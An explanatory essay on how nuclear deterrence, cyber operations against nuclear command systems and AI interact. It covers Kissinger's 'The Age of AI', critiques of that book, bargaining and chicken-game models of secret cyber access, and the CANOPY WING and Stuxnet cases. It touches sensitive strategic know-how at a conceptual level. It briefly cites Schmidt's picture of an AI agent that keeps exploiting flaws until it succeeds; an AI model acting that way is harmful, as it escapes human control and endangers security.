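# Nuclear weapons, cyber operations and artificial intelligence as a combined threat to security policy

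## The three technologies and why analysts join them

Security analysts increasingly treat nuclear weapons, cyber operations and artificial intelligence (AI) as one problem. Nuclear weapons have shaped relations between the great powers since 1945. Cyber operations use computer networks to spy on, alter, disrupt or damage a target, and intelligence services and armed forces now carry them out routinely. AI is the newest of the three and is relevant to both of the others. It can help analysts search satellite images for missile launchers and help programmers find faults in software, some of which runs on military networks.

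Analysts study nuclear weapons, cyber operations and AI together partly because a cyber intrusion into nuclear systems could have worse consequences than the theft of money from a bank. An intruder in the network that carries nuclear launch orders could leave a government unsure whether it can still retaliate, and that government may then act sooner than it otherwise would. AI could help the intruder get in, help the defender detect the intrusion, or mislead both about what has happened. Analysts disagree about how likely any of this is and how much of it is new, but most use concepts that strategists first developed for nuclear weapons alone.

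### Deterrence, second strike and command

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear-armed states threaten each other with national destruction, and the threat is credible only if the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. In an interview with Rodriguez about AI and nuclear weapons, Nikita Lalwani described it as the central pillar of nuclear deterrence, because striking first would be suicidal while both sides have it.

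Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a report for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), list five ways states protect their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as a second strike: building more weapons than an attacker could destroy at once, hiding them, keeping them on the move, hardening their shelters, and loosening control over launch. One way to loosen control is predelegation, in which leaders give lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Some states also maintain a nuclear triad of land, sea and air systems, so that no single method of attack can eliminate the whole force. Ellison and colleagues hold that no second strike is invulnerable, even with such measures.

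Counterforce attacks aim to destroy or disable an opponent's nuclear forces or their command. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* gives the usual reasons why a fully successful one is nearly impossible today. The attacker does not know where every mobile launcher and submarine is, and it lacks missiles fast and precise enough to destroy every silo before the defender fires. Governments still pursue partial versions, because few leaders like to tell voters that their safety depends on their country remaining vulnerable to attack. This policy is called damage limitation. A state can strike enemy weapons before launch, intercept them in flight, or disrupt the order to fire, and Ellison and colleagues find that the more advanced militaries increasingly attempt all three at once.

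Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival has a reason to use nuclear weapons first. It can erode slowly, when a state that suspects its rival of preparing a disarming strike builds more weapons in response. It can also fail within hours, when leaders in a crisis fear that they must use their weapons or lose them. In *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the opening essay of a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) write that the classic theory assumed leaders calculate rationally, which later research in psychology has undermined. People under time pressure rely on mental shortcuts and make large, systematic errors.

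Inadvertent escalation is nuclear use that results from conventional or cyber action not meant to provoke it. Entanglement, the sharing of sensors, networks or weapons between nuclear and conventional missions, makes such escalation more likely. For example, if one satellite warns of both conventional and nuclear missiles, an enemy who blinds it to win a conventional battle may appear to be starting a nuclear attack.

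Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts and communication links through which leaders detect an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. In outline, a satellite detects the heat of a missile launch, radars track the missile, officers at command posts judge whether the attack is real, the leader decides, and coded orders go out to the crews. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports an estimate that the American network comprises more than 250 ground, space, undersea and airborne systems. The network must deliver a genuine order even under attack and must never deliver a false one. These aims conflict because every extra check against a false order could also stop a real one. Some states also plan for launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land.

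### Exploits and the kinds of AI at issue

An exploit is a working method of using a software or hardware flaw to gain access or cause an effect. Suppose a program reserves memory for a hundred characters but does not check how many a user sends. An attacker can send a longer message, and the excess can spill into neighbouring memory carrying instructions that the computer may run as if they belonged to the program. From there the attacker may reach other machines on the same network. The exploit works until a defender learns of the flaw and corrects it, or a routine update happens to remove it.

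The term AI covers systems with different military uses. Pattern-recognition systems learn from examples to sort sensor data, for instance to distinguish the sound of a submarine from the noise of the sea or a missile launcher from a lorry. Language models learn from very large collections of text and can summarise intelligence reports or propose courses of action. An agent is a language model with access to tools, which let it take a long series of steps towards a goal. It can, for example, read a program's code, find a flaw, write an exploit, run it, and try again if it fails. Pattern-recognition systems can misidentify an object, language models can make a persuasive but wrong recommendation, and agents can carry out an attack before anyone stops them, so a safeguard against one of these failures may not prevent the others.

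It also matters which part of NC3 uses AI. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire rejects the slogan "no AI in NC3" and expects AI to greatly benefit early warning and detection. The restriction that the US National Security Commission on AI recommended in 2021 concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even specialists blur this distinction. Trinkunas and Lin describe a 2024 agreement between Washington and Beijing as one that keeps AI out of nuclear command and control, while Ellison and colleagues describe a pledge that AI would not replace human control over nuclear weapons. The second description is more accurate, and the pledge it describes still allows AI in sensors and analysis.

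### Five properties compared

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Cyber operations | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | One weapon can destroy a city; a large arsenal can destroy a country | Mostly theft, disruption and repairable damage; occasional physical sabotage | None alone; depends on the weapon, network or decision it serves |
| Visibility | Numbers largely known; locations of mobile forces secret | Methods secret; disclosure lets the target close the flaw | Large data centres visible; a model's abilities and reasoning hard to judge, even for its owner |
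| Cost and spread | Very costly; nine states | Cheap to enter; costly against well-protected military networks | Costly to train at the frontier; cheap to copy and run |
| Civilian use | Reactors share materials and skills with weapons; warheads have almost no civilian use | Civilian and military systems share networks, software and flaws | Used throughout the economy |
| Speed | About half an hour between continents, less from a nearby submarine | Effects within seconds, often after months of preparation | Analysis and action faster than human thought |

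The technologies differ most in destructive power. The journalist David Sanger told the Los Angeles Review of Books that nuclear weapons are in many ways the opposite of cyber weapons, because a state either detonates a bomb or does not. Cyber operations can range from taking down a website for an afternoon to sabotaging a factory, which is part of their appeal. In *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, Perkovich and Levite consider cyber the most versatile type of technology, and they stress that entry is easier than for nuclear and advanced conventional weapons.

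For a nuclear force to be stable, the opponent should know roughly how many missiles exist but not where all of them are. A submarine deters because opponents know it exists but don't know its position. It is harder to reveal a cyber exploit's existence while keeping the rest secret, because the attacker usually has to reveal something about where it works, and the target can then start looking for it.

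AI falls between the other two in cost. Anyone with modest equipment can run a model that its developer has released, but training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few firms can make. For that reason, several of the proposals reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) treat advanced chips as a counterpart to the enriched uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors monitor.

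Time pressure in a nuclear crisis has sources other than AI, although speed is the property most often attributed to AI alone. Trinkunas and Lin trace much of the pressure to fixed land-based missiles, which a state may lose if it waits to launch them. A country that relied on submarines and aircraft could wait to fire until warheads had verifiably struck. AI may shorten the time available for a decision, but missile flight times and the choice to keep weapons in silos had made it short long before.

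### The argument of *The Age of AI*

The best-known case for joining the three comes from Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, who had written about nuclear strategy since the 1950s. Segal's *Kissinger on Cyberspace* describes about twenty pages on digital technology in Kissinger's book *World Order* (2014), in which he already made the cyber half of the argument, that outsiders find national capabilities hard to assess and the major powers are reluctant to show what they have. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts his 2018 essay on AI for *The Atlantic*, in which he warned that machines would make larger mistakes than people do, and make them faster. He made the full argument in *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* (2021), written with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer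 scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

The argument starts with the Cold War, when nuclear technology, as Kissinger said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), "was large and could be counted". *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Gardels's account of the book, describes how negotiators tallied warheads and launchers, surveillance verified the tallies, and leaders talked regularly. Each side could therefore estimate what the other could do, and the two reached a rough balance that discouraged both deliberate war and war by misjudgement.

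Cyber weapons break the first link in this chain. Their effect depends on the target not knowing about them, so a state that displays one to deter others risks making it useless. Attackers can also disguise where an operation came from. Neither side can draw up a reliable inventory, so nobody can say whether a balance exists.

AI undermines a different assumption. Both deterrence and disarmament depend on predicting how an opponent will reason, and strategists have always assumed that the opponent is human. Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* quotes the book as saying that an AI that flies an aircraft or scans for targets "follows its own logic, which may be inscrutable to an adversary". It will also usually act faster than people can think. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher also suggest that even the owner of an AI weapon may not know exactly how powerful it is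 or what it will do. *Machines Don't Blink* (2021), an excerpt published in *Newsweek*, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself and arrived at concepts of the game that are not quite human.

They conclude that rivals can no longer tell how much superiority would matter or how much inferiority would be dangerous, so each will build against the worst case. Schmidt added at the Council on Foreign Relations that in an active cyberwar there might be no time for people to make the decision. In the same answer, he called launch-on-warning systems "automatic weapon systems", which conflates systems that remove the person from the decision with ones that leave a person to decide under severe time pressure.

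This argument's picture of the Cold War is too simple. Trinkunas and Lin cite the historian Francis Gavin's view that the United States never truly accepted that enemy nuclear weapons should deter it, and that its war plans reflected a hope of making nuclear war winnable. Nuclear progress was also not always easy to see. According to the Modern War Institute, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the result. Counts became dependable only after years of satellite reconnaissance and negotiation. The contrast with AI still holds in a weaker form, because nuclear weapons could be counted once the rivals had agreed to do so.

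The point about disclosure holds for a particular exploit but less so for cyber power in general. Trinkunas and Lin note that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. Rivals can learn from such admissions that American operators are skilled, but not which of their own networks those operators can enter today, which is what would matter in a crisis. This creates the cyber commitment problem, in which a state cannot prove it holds a cyber advantage without giving the target the information it needs to remove that advantage.

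Inscrutability is the hardest step to assess, because its importance depends on the task. One of Schmidt's examples was halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at MIT found by using AI to search a vast number of compounds. Kissinger remarked that nobody could explain why the method had picked it. Yet chemists could test the drug in a laboratory, so the missing explanation did little harm. An officer with a few minutes to judge a nuclear alarm cannot run such a test, and there have been almost no real attacks from which a warning system could learn. The book's argument about inscrutability is therefore strongest for warning and launch, and much weaker for tasks whose results people have time to check.

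An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, closely follows the book's argument and credits Kissinger's late work. Written after the war in Gaza began, it predicts that AI "joined to the destructiveness of nuclear weapons" and to the destabilising nature of cyber weapons will have a profound effect on security policy. It argues that a state that discloses a cyber weapon almost certainly loses the use of it, whereas a nuclear weapon keeps its power after disclosure. States therefore hide their cyber weapons, and fear of a knockout blow in cyberspace may lead them to favour striking first over waiting. AI adds a separate logic that people cannot follow. Humans can override it, but doing so slows the response and may leave a state vulnerable to an enemy whose systems run at machine speed.

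The same Hoover Institution essay opens much more sceptically. Napoleon's army advanced on Moscow at about 14 kilometres a day in 1812 and Hitler's at about 10 in 1941, according to the military historian Trevor Dupuy. Better machines did not produce a faster march, because enemies adapt and because doctrine and tactics matter more than equipment. The essay exempts deterrence and wartime decision-making from this lesson without quite explaining why. One possible defence is that armies adapt through repeated fighting, and nuclear crises are too rare and too short for that. The essay's description of AI's spread as "rapid, undetectable, and inexpensive" is also too sweeping, because it suits the copying of existing models but not the chip factories and data centres needed to build new ones.

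### What the grouping asserts

Analysts who treat the three technologies together tend to claim that each is dangerous, that each makes the others more dangerous, and that policy for one will fail if governments make it without considering the other two. The quality of the evidence varies widely between these claims.

Nuclear weapons are plainly dangerous, but the danger of cyber operations and AI needs some argument. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a review of *The Age of AI* for Diplomatic Courier, Joshua Huminski says the book presents AI as a triple threat: it is easy to develop and deploy, it has both civilian and military uses, and it has great destructive potential. According to the book, no earlier technology combined all three. A US Air Force officer who reviewed it for Air University Press doubts that its historical comparisons show AI to be so different from earlier inventions.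 The destructive potential is the weakest part of the description. An AI system that sorts radar returns, for example, can do harm only through the missile battery or commander that relies on it, so the case that AI is dangerous already depends on how it is combined with weapons and the people who command them.

The distinctive claim is that each technology makes the others more dangerous. Establishing this requires causal pathways, not just shared properties such as being hard to see, and the literature offers several. According to Jaworek's account for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Schmidt described an AI that, once directed to find and exploit flaws, keeps attacking until it succeeds. A cyber operation could cut nuclear forces off from their commanders. AI might locate hidden launchers. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI could shorten the time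 for judgment and tempt leaders under stress to trust a machine over themselves. A cyber intruder can also corrupt the data from which an AI model learns.

Each of these pathways can also increase safety. Trinkunas and Lin, though pessimistic overall, suggest that spying through an opponent's networks can correct a mistaken fear of attack, that AI can separate real signals from noise, and that good cyber defence keeps lines of command open. Decoys and corrupted data could make an AI-equipped attacker doubt that it had found every missile. The book's argument therefore supports the possibility that the technologies make each other more dangerous, and gives good reason to look for this where they interact, but it does not establish the direction or size of the effect.

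The claim that separate policies must fail is the least well supported part of the argument. Gardels reports that Kissinger and his co-authors recommend that nuclear states review their fail-safe systems to guard against cyberattacks on command and early warning. That is sensible, but one government could do it for its own nuclear forces without any common policy on cyber operations or AI. The same is true of two ideas in Trinkunas and Lin, which are to keep hardwired, human-operated warning systems separate from other networks and to move away from silos that force a quick decision. The argument does show that a nuclear planner who ignores hacking and AI will miss real threats. Sam Winter-Levy also told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what a state with superior AI could force on its rivals, so a forecast of AI's effect on world power is incomplete if it leaves nuclear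 weapons out. These points fall well short of showing that governments must regulate all three technologies together.

### The case against the grouping

Many critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and found broad agreement among scholars that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because most of what the competitors are building is not a weapon. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) also take a broader view in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. They analyse AI by the functions of statecraft it strengthens or threatens, and deterrence is one of several.

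The Modern War Institute adds strategically important differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Filters on aircraft can detect a nuclear test, but nothing similar will show when a rival's AI passes some decisive threshold. The atomic bomb changed politics within weeks, while electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies. Software that people can download may well spread faster than power lines did. Private firms lead the development of AI, and some of them release their models to everyone. AI also raises the problem of alignment, which means ensuring that a highly capable system keeps to its owners' aims. Nuclear history has no equivalent, because a bomb has no aims of its own.

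The American Prospect's reviewer (2021) argues that the book presents AI as a single, superhuman and inevitable entity, and so obscures the labour, commercial interests and well-documented failures behind actual products. Sutherlin (2023), reviewing *The Age of AI* for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, finds the analysis nebulous and asks how the limits that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher call for would come about. Both criticisms are sound, because the claim that "AI" destabilises deterrence is too vague to test unless it specifies a capability, such as image recognition that lets one navy follow another's submarines.

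Yet the objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is stronger against an analogy with nuclear weapons than against a combined threat. AI can endanger nuclear deterrence without resembling nuclear weapons if someone can apply it to nuclear forces or their command, and a general-purpose technology is easier to apply there than a narrow one. Hatz defends even the analogy for certain purposes, none of which requires AI to be a kind of bomb. It supplies a vocabulary for strategic problems, it widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, and people can learn from its failures. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed nuclear technology under international control. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance; other countries could be expected to reject a scheme that locked in one country's lead in AI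 for the same reason.

A second criticism is that cyber operations have rarely caused great harm. Segal, whom Kissinger's earlier warnings did not persuade, judged cyberattacks to be mainly an economic threat and cited sceptics such as Thomas Rid and Jon Lindsay, who see their impact as limited. If the harm is modest, nuclear-style threats are the wrong response. A review in War on the Rocks of the book *Cyber Persistence Theory* argues that threats of violence do not dissuade hackers because the threatened punishment is far out of proportion to the injury. The record mostly supports the sceptics. Trinkunas and Lin list Russian operations against Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine, and the Stuxnet program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. They observe that the effects of new weapons in Ukraine, including cyber weapons, have differed from prewar predictions, and that their use there has not so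 far contributed to nuclear escalation.

The best reply comes from Lindsay himself. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) agree that commentators routinely exaggerate cyberwar as a substitute for weapons of mass destruction. They argue that cyber operations usually complement other kinds of power, and that this is dangerous in one unusual situation. A state that hacks its opponent's nuclear weapons or NC3 during nuclear brinkmanship can undermine deterrence and make war more likely. The harm would come from the nuclear weapons, so the small direct harm done by past hacking is little guide to it. No such war has happened. Ellison and colleagues recall the retort of Alain Enthoven, a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The argument therefore depends on theory and on substitutes for experience.

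Other analysts group the technologies differently. Ellison and colleagues examine five: hypersonic missiles (which can manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound), cyber weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, space systems, and AI. They chose these because they bear on nuclear operations, and they ask whether each one helps a state strike first, disrupt command, or protect its own second strike. They also complain that discussion of new technology and nuclear weapons is often "both alarmist and unspecific". The roundtable that Trinkunas and Lin introduce covers cyber, AI, space-based weapons, and advanced conventional weapons, including hypersonic missiles. An earlier book, *Striking Power*, which Perez discusses in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots*, grouped cyber weapons with robots and space weapons.

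These lists suit a somewhat different question. Anyone asking whether a nuclear force would survive an attack has to include fast missiles and satellites, because locating a launcher with AI achieves nothing unless a weapon can then destroy it. Trinkunas and Lin describe the threat to mobile missiles and submarines as a combination of AI-enabled surveillance, autonomous vehicles and very fast munitions. Anyone asking why rivals misjudge each other's strength has more reason to single out cyber operations and AI. A rival can observe hypersonic missiles and satellites and, in principle, count them, which makes them more like nuclear weapons in this respect than like an exploit or a trained model. The narrower grouping is therefore defensible for problems of secrecy, misperception and bargaining, but it leaves out technologies that an account of counterforce needs.

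## Secret cyber access to nuclear command and the failure of bargaining

Two states that would both prefer a settlement can still go to war if one of them has an advantage that it would lose by revealing it. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay apply this idea to a nuclear crisis in which one state has secretly hacked its rival's NC3 and knows that the rival may be unable to retaliate. If the attacker reveals this, the rival will look for the intrusion and remove it. So the attacker stays silent, the rival keeps making threats that it may no longer be able to carry out, and both have reason to stand firm.

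Analysts more often worry about an attack on NC3 that the victim discovers, because a government that expects to lose its weapons may fire them first. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but add that a government that learns its forces are weaker than it believed might compromise instead. They consider an undetected intrusion more dangerous because a government that has noticed nothing has no reason to compromise.

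### Why nuclear threats survive disclosure and cyber threats do not

Most military advantages shrink once the enemy knows about them, because an army can prepare for a plan it has discovered and a pilot can stay outside a missile's known range. Knowledge helps much less against nuclear weapons, because a single missile that gets through can destroy a capital city. Nuclear states can therefore reveal much of their arsenals without losing much of their advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that the Soviet Union, though secretive about most military matters, paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let satellites watch its missile and submarine bases.

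They connect this openness to a widely used theory of why wars happen. War is costly, so two governments that agree about its likely result could both gain by settling on similar terms without fighting. The governments may fail to settle if they expect different results, and each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength, which makes the disagreement worse. Fighting eventually shows which of them was wrong. According to this theory, deterrence works when an opponent learns before a war what fighting would have revealed, and visible nuclear arsenals provide that information unusually well.

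Some advantages cannot be shared in this way. Japan could not have used its plan for Pearl Harbor as a threat, because the United States would have dispersed its fleet and gone on alert, and no American promise to do otherwise would have been credible. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the military commitment problem. Cyber operations have an extreme version of it, the cyber commitment problem. A previously unknown software flaw can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars but is worth almost nothing once it is public. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are "better used than threatened", and that the opposite is true of nuclear weapons. A later book chapter, *Cyber Deception versus Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), is based on the same contrast.

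A vague warning doesn't solve the problem, because the target cannot tell it from a bluff. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) reach a related result in a formal model. Their defender tries to deter cyberattacks with claims about its power to retaliate that any defender could make and nobody can check. The model has no equilibrium in which the defender always reports its strength accurately, because if attackers believed such reports, a weak defender would claim to be strong. A general reputation for skill may still discourage some challenges. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States gained such a reputation from leaks about its hacking, although officials had not wanted the leaks and complained that they exposed its methods.

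The argument becomes alarming when the hidden advantage concerns nuclear forces. *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* notes that every part of the American nuclear enterprise makes significant use of computers. An intruder might blind the sensors that detect an attack, block genuine orders, insert false ones, or interfere with the launch and guidance of missiles. If the intrusion succeeds and remains secret, the two governments no longer share an estimate of what a war would do to each of them, and they enter the next crisis with incompatible ideas about who should back down.

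Allies could make this worse. A country that relies on another's nuclear protection may provoke its enemies more freely because it doesn't know that the protection has failed. If the protector instead holds the secret advantage, its allies, not knowing why it is so confident, may think it is taking reckless risks and begin to make their own security arrangements.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, two states dispute something worth 100 to each, and a war would inflict losses worth 10 on each side. The attacker has secretly disabled part of the target's NC3 and knows that it would now win a war with probability 0.9. The target, unaware of this, puts the attacker's chance at 0.5.

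The attacker expects 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war, so it will not accept a settlement that gives it less than 80. The target expects to keep half the prize on average and to lose 10 in the war, which leaves it with 40. It will therefore concede at most 60, so no division of the prize satisfies both.

If the attacker reveals the intrusion and the target can then repair its network, the attacker's chance of winning falls back to 0.5, and the target will still concede no more than 60. The attacker does better by keeping the intrusion secret and fighting for an expected 80. The table compares this case with two others, one in which the target cannot repair the damage and one in which war costs more.

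| Case | Attacker's chance of winning (attacker's view / target's view) | Cost of war to each side | Least the attacker accepts | Most the target concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret access | 0.9 / 0.5 | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| Access disclosed, then repaired | 0.5 / 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Access disclosed, repair impossible | 0.9 / 0.9 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Secret access, costlier war | 0.9 / 0.5 | 25 | 65 | 75 |

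If the target could not repair its network, the attacker could solve the problem by disclosing its access, because the target would see how weak it was and could offer between 80 and 100. Secrecy causes a war here only because the attacker loses its advantage by revealing it.

In general, let V be the value of the prize, let pA and pB be the probabilities that the attacker and the target give to an attacker's victory, and let cA and cB be their costs of war. The attacker demands at least pA·V − cA, and the target concedes at most pB·V + cB. No bargain exists when the demand is greater than the concession, which means

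(pA − pB)V > cA + cB.

In the example, the left side is 40 and the right side is 20. Raising each state's cost to 25 brings the right side to 50 and makes a bargain possible again. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) likewise describes how hidden cyber operations can narrow or eliminate the range of possible bargains, so that a state that uses them to limit the damage of a nuclear war makes such a war more likely to start.

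The condition is hard to apply to nuclear war. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the left side cannot exceed V. If the two sides' combined losses in a nuclear war would exceed the value of the prize, as they nearly always would, then some bargain exists however wrong the target is. A successful intrusion reduces the attacker's expected losses, because fewer missiles would reach it, but not the target's.

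Governments can nevertheless fail to find a bargain that exists. In the last row of the table, the target would concede up to 75 if it had to, but it wrongly believes that the attacker would settle for 0.5 × 100 − 25 = 25. If the target makes a final offer of 30, the attacker refuses and fights. War happens because the target has misjudged what the attacker would accept, and the attacker cannot correct the mistake without giving up its advantage. This is the more plausible route to nuclear war, because leaders in a nuclear crisis usually expect the other side to back down.

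### A hidden capability in the game of chicken

Strategists often represent such a crisis as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, starts from the version of this game that theorists use for nuclear deterrence. It adds uncertainty about whether one or both players have a "left-of-launch" cyber capability, a way to stop the opponent's missiles before they leave the ground.

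*A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game* (Soper, 2019) finds the equilibria of a modified game of chicken in which the players can launch preemptive cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). When both players have advanced cyber capabilities, conflict is more likely, whether or not they know about each other's capabilities. When only one has them and both know it, the imbalance stabilises the crisis because the stronger player stands firm. When the players are unsure about each other's capabilities, an imbalance can stabilise or destabilise the crisis, depending on their prior beliefs.

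A small game with invented payoffs shows how all of these results can arise. A player who stands firm while the other gives way gains 10, and the other loses 10. If both give way, neither gains or loses. If both stand firm, they go to war and each loses 100. Standing firm is then worthwhile only if the opponent is less than 10 percent likely to stand firm too.

If one player can disable most of the other's missiles, it would lose only 5 in a war. That is less than the 10 it would lose by giving way, so it stands firm whatever the opponent does. An opponent who knows this gives way, and there is no war. If both players have this ability, both stand firm and war is certain.

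The result is less tidy when the target does not know whether its rival has the ability. If the target thinks there is a 20 percent chance, standing firm is too dangerous and it gives way. If it thinks the chance is only 5 percent, there is an equilibrium in which it stands firm, a rival without the ability gives way, and a rival with the ability fights. War then happens 5 percent of the time, and it happens precisely when the target's nuclear deterrent has secretly failed. (The game also has a peaceful equilibrium at 5 percent, in which the target always gives way, so the numbers alone do not settle what happens.)

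Soper's results support Gartzke and Lindsay on the danger of hidden capabilities, but not a general claim that cyber weapons destabilise nuclear deterrence. A known imbalance can prevent a war, but to the weaker state's disadvantage. That state would have good reason to build more weapons or hide them better before the next crisis, a response that a one-shot game leaves out.

### Six possible outcomes

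So far the target has either known about the intrusion or not. Gartzke and Lindsay distinguish six outcomes by asking whether an attacker has really compromised the target's NC3, whether the target detects a compromise, and whether it can remove what it detects. In their scheme, a target can also detect an intrusion that never happened, because its monitoring is faulty or an opponent has planted misleading signs.

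| What the target finds | No real compromise | Real compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence | War |
| An intrusion it cannot remove | Bluff, or pressure to use weapons before losing them | Coercion, or pressure to use weapons before losing them |
| An intrusion it removes | Spiral of hostility | Spiral of hostility |

"War" means a higher risk of war, which is the outcome in the worked example, where the target relies on forces that would fail. If nobody has compromised the system and the target finds nothing, both sides judge the balance correctly and deterrence holds.

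A target that finds an intrusion but cannot remove it learns that it is weaker than it thought, and the attacker can use this to extract concessions. The opportunity is short because the target will be repairing its systems, and once it finishes, it can go back on any agreement. Gartzke and Lindsay suggest that the attacker would need to back its demands with visible forces, such as troops on alert, before the opportunity passes. If the intrusion is imaginary, the opponent gets the same leverage without having any access, which is why Gartzke and Lindsay call that outcome a bluff. In both cases the target might fire its weapons instead of negotiating. A partial discovery would be especially dangerous, since the target might try to save weapons it has already lost.

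Removing an intrusion restores the military balance, but the target may treat its rival's next move with more suspicion because it now has evidence that the rival was preparing to disable its nuclear forces. A false alarm can also raise suspicion in this way.

The table omits the case of an attacker who is wrong about its own access. A routine software update can close a security hole without anyone noticing that an intruder was using it. The target's NC3 then works and the target has detected nothing, so the table predicts deterrence. But the attacker still believes it can disable the target's missiles and may therefore stand firm. Both sides would then be confident, the attacker mistakenly, and a war would be far more destructive for the attacker than it expected.

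### Why unequal pairs look most dangerous

Gartzke and Lindsay expect the worst risk when a strong cyber power faces a weak one, and their main example is the United States and North Korea. American operators are better placed to enter North Korea's NC3 than North Korean operators are to enter the American system, and North Korea is less likely to notice an intrusion. The United States also has a strong motive, because North Korea's small arsenal makes it more plausible that a cyberattack, together with missile strikes and missile defence, could prevent most of the retaliation. North Korea, meanwhile, may take great risks because it believes its weapons will make the United States back down. Secret preparations that would protect Americans if deterrence failed therefore also make that failure more likely.

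They think the United States and China are also at risk, but China has a better chance of finding an intrusion, which makes coercion or a spiral of hostility more likely. India and Pakistan are more evenly matched. Each has weaknesses that tempt the other, but both may lack the skill to exploit them. Short warning times make their rivalry dangerous anyway. They consider deterrence most reliable between two strong powers, such as the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

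This seems to contradict Soper's finding that conflict is more likely when both sides have advanced cyber capabilities. The two make different assumptions about defence. Gartzke and Lindsay expect a state that is good at breaking into networks to be good at protecting its own, so two strong states mostly keep each other out. In Soper's model, an advanced capability makes a preemptive attack more attractive. Which account is closer to the truth depends on whether skilled attackers also secure their own NC3, which cannot be determined from either the table or the game.

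The North Korean example is partly out of date. Gartzke and Lindsay wrote in 2016 that North Korea had about a dozen bombs and no meaningful way to deliver them. It has since tested missiles with the range to reach the United States, which makes a failed attempt to disarm it much more dangerous. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider cites a 2022 law in which North Korea threatens to use nuclear weapons first if an attack on important strategic targets appears to be "on the horizon". A state with that policy might act on the suspicion of an intrusion alone. Gartzke and Lindsay, by contrast, assume that a weak state will usually underestimate its vulnerability. Both can be true of the same government at different stages of a crisis.

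### What governments have tried

Gartzke and Lindsay's main historical evidence for plans to attack NC3 is CANOPY WING, an American Cold War programme. An East German intelligence officer obtained classified documents about it, allegedly from a source in NATO. Gartzke and Lindsay report that, according to these documents, the programme included short-circuiting communications and weapons with microscopic carbon fibres, jamming communications just before an attack so that the other side could not retaliate, and destroying command centres with guided weapons. It also included computer-simulated voices that would give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

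The list shows that American planners had seriously considered disabling Soviet command as part of a first strike. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that such a plan makes little sense without an attack on the nuclear forces themselves, because an enemy that has lost its communications for a few hours will restore them and expect the worst. Restoring them would also make much of the attacker's intelligence obsolete, so the attacker would have one good chance and would have to use it rather than threaten to.

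CANOPY WING relied on electronic warfare and physical attack, not cyber operations, and Gartzke and Lindsay only infer that planners have since added hacking to such plans. The account became public through East German espionage, and Gartzke and Lindsay concede that the details are sketchy. Nobody knows whether the measures would have worked. The bargaining argument also requires the programme to have stayed secret, but according to Lindsay, Warsaw Pact officials learned of it and said it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". The case is closer to one in which the target discovers the threat, and no war followed.

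Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, is better evidence about cyber operations. The United States and Israel were willing to secretly infiltrate another country's sensitive nuclear facilities and cause physical damage. Gartzke and Lindsay say that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that defenders patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery. It is a clear example of how much an attacker can lose through disclosure.

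Stuxnet attacked uranium enrichment, not nuclear command, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. A centrifuge hall also runs for years, so an intruder can cause damage slowly and correct mistakes, whereas an attack on NC3 would have to work at a particular moment, perhaps after lying unused for months. Stuxnet also was not part of a crisis in which Iran relied on a deterrent that had secretly failed. The case supports the premise that cyber advantages are fragile, but it does not show whether hiding one has ever caused bargaining to fail.

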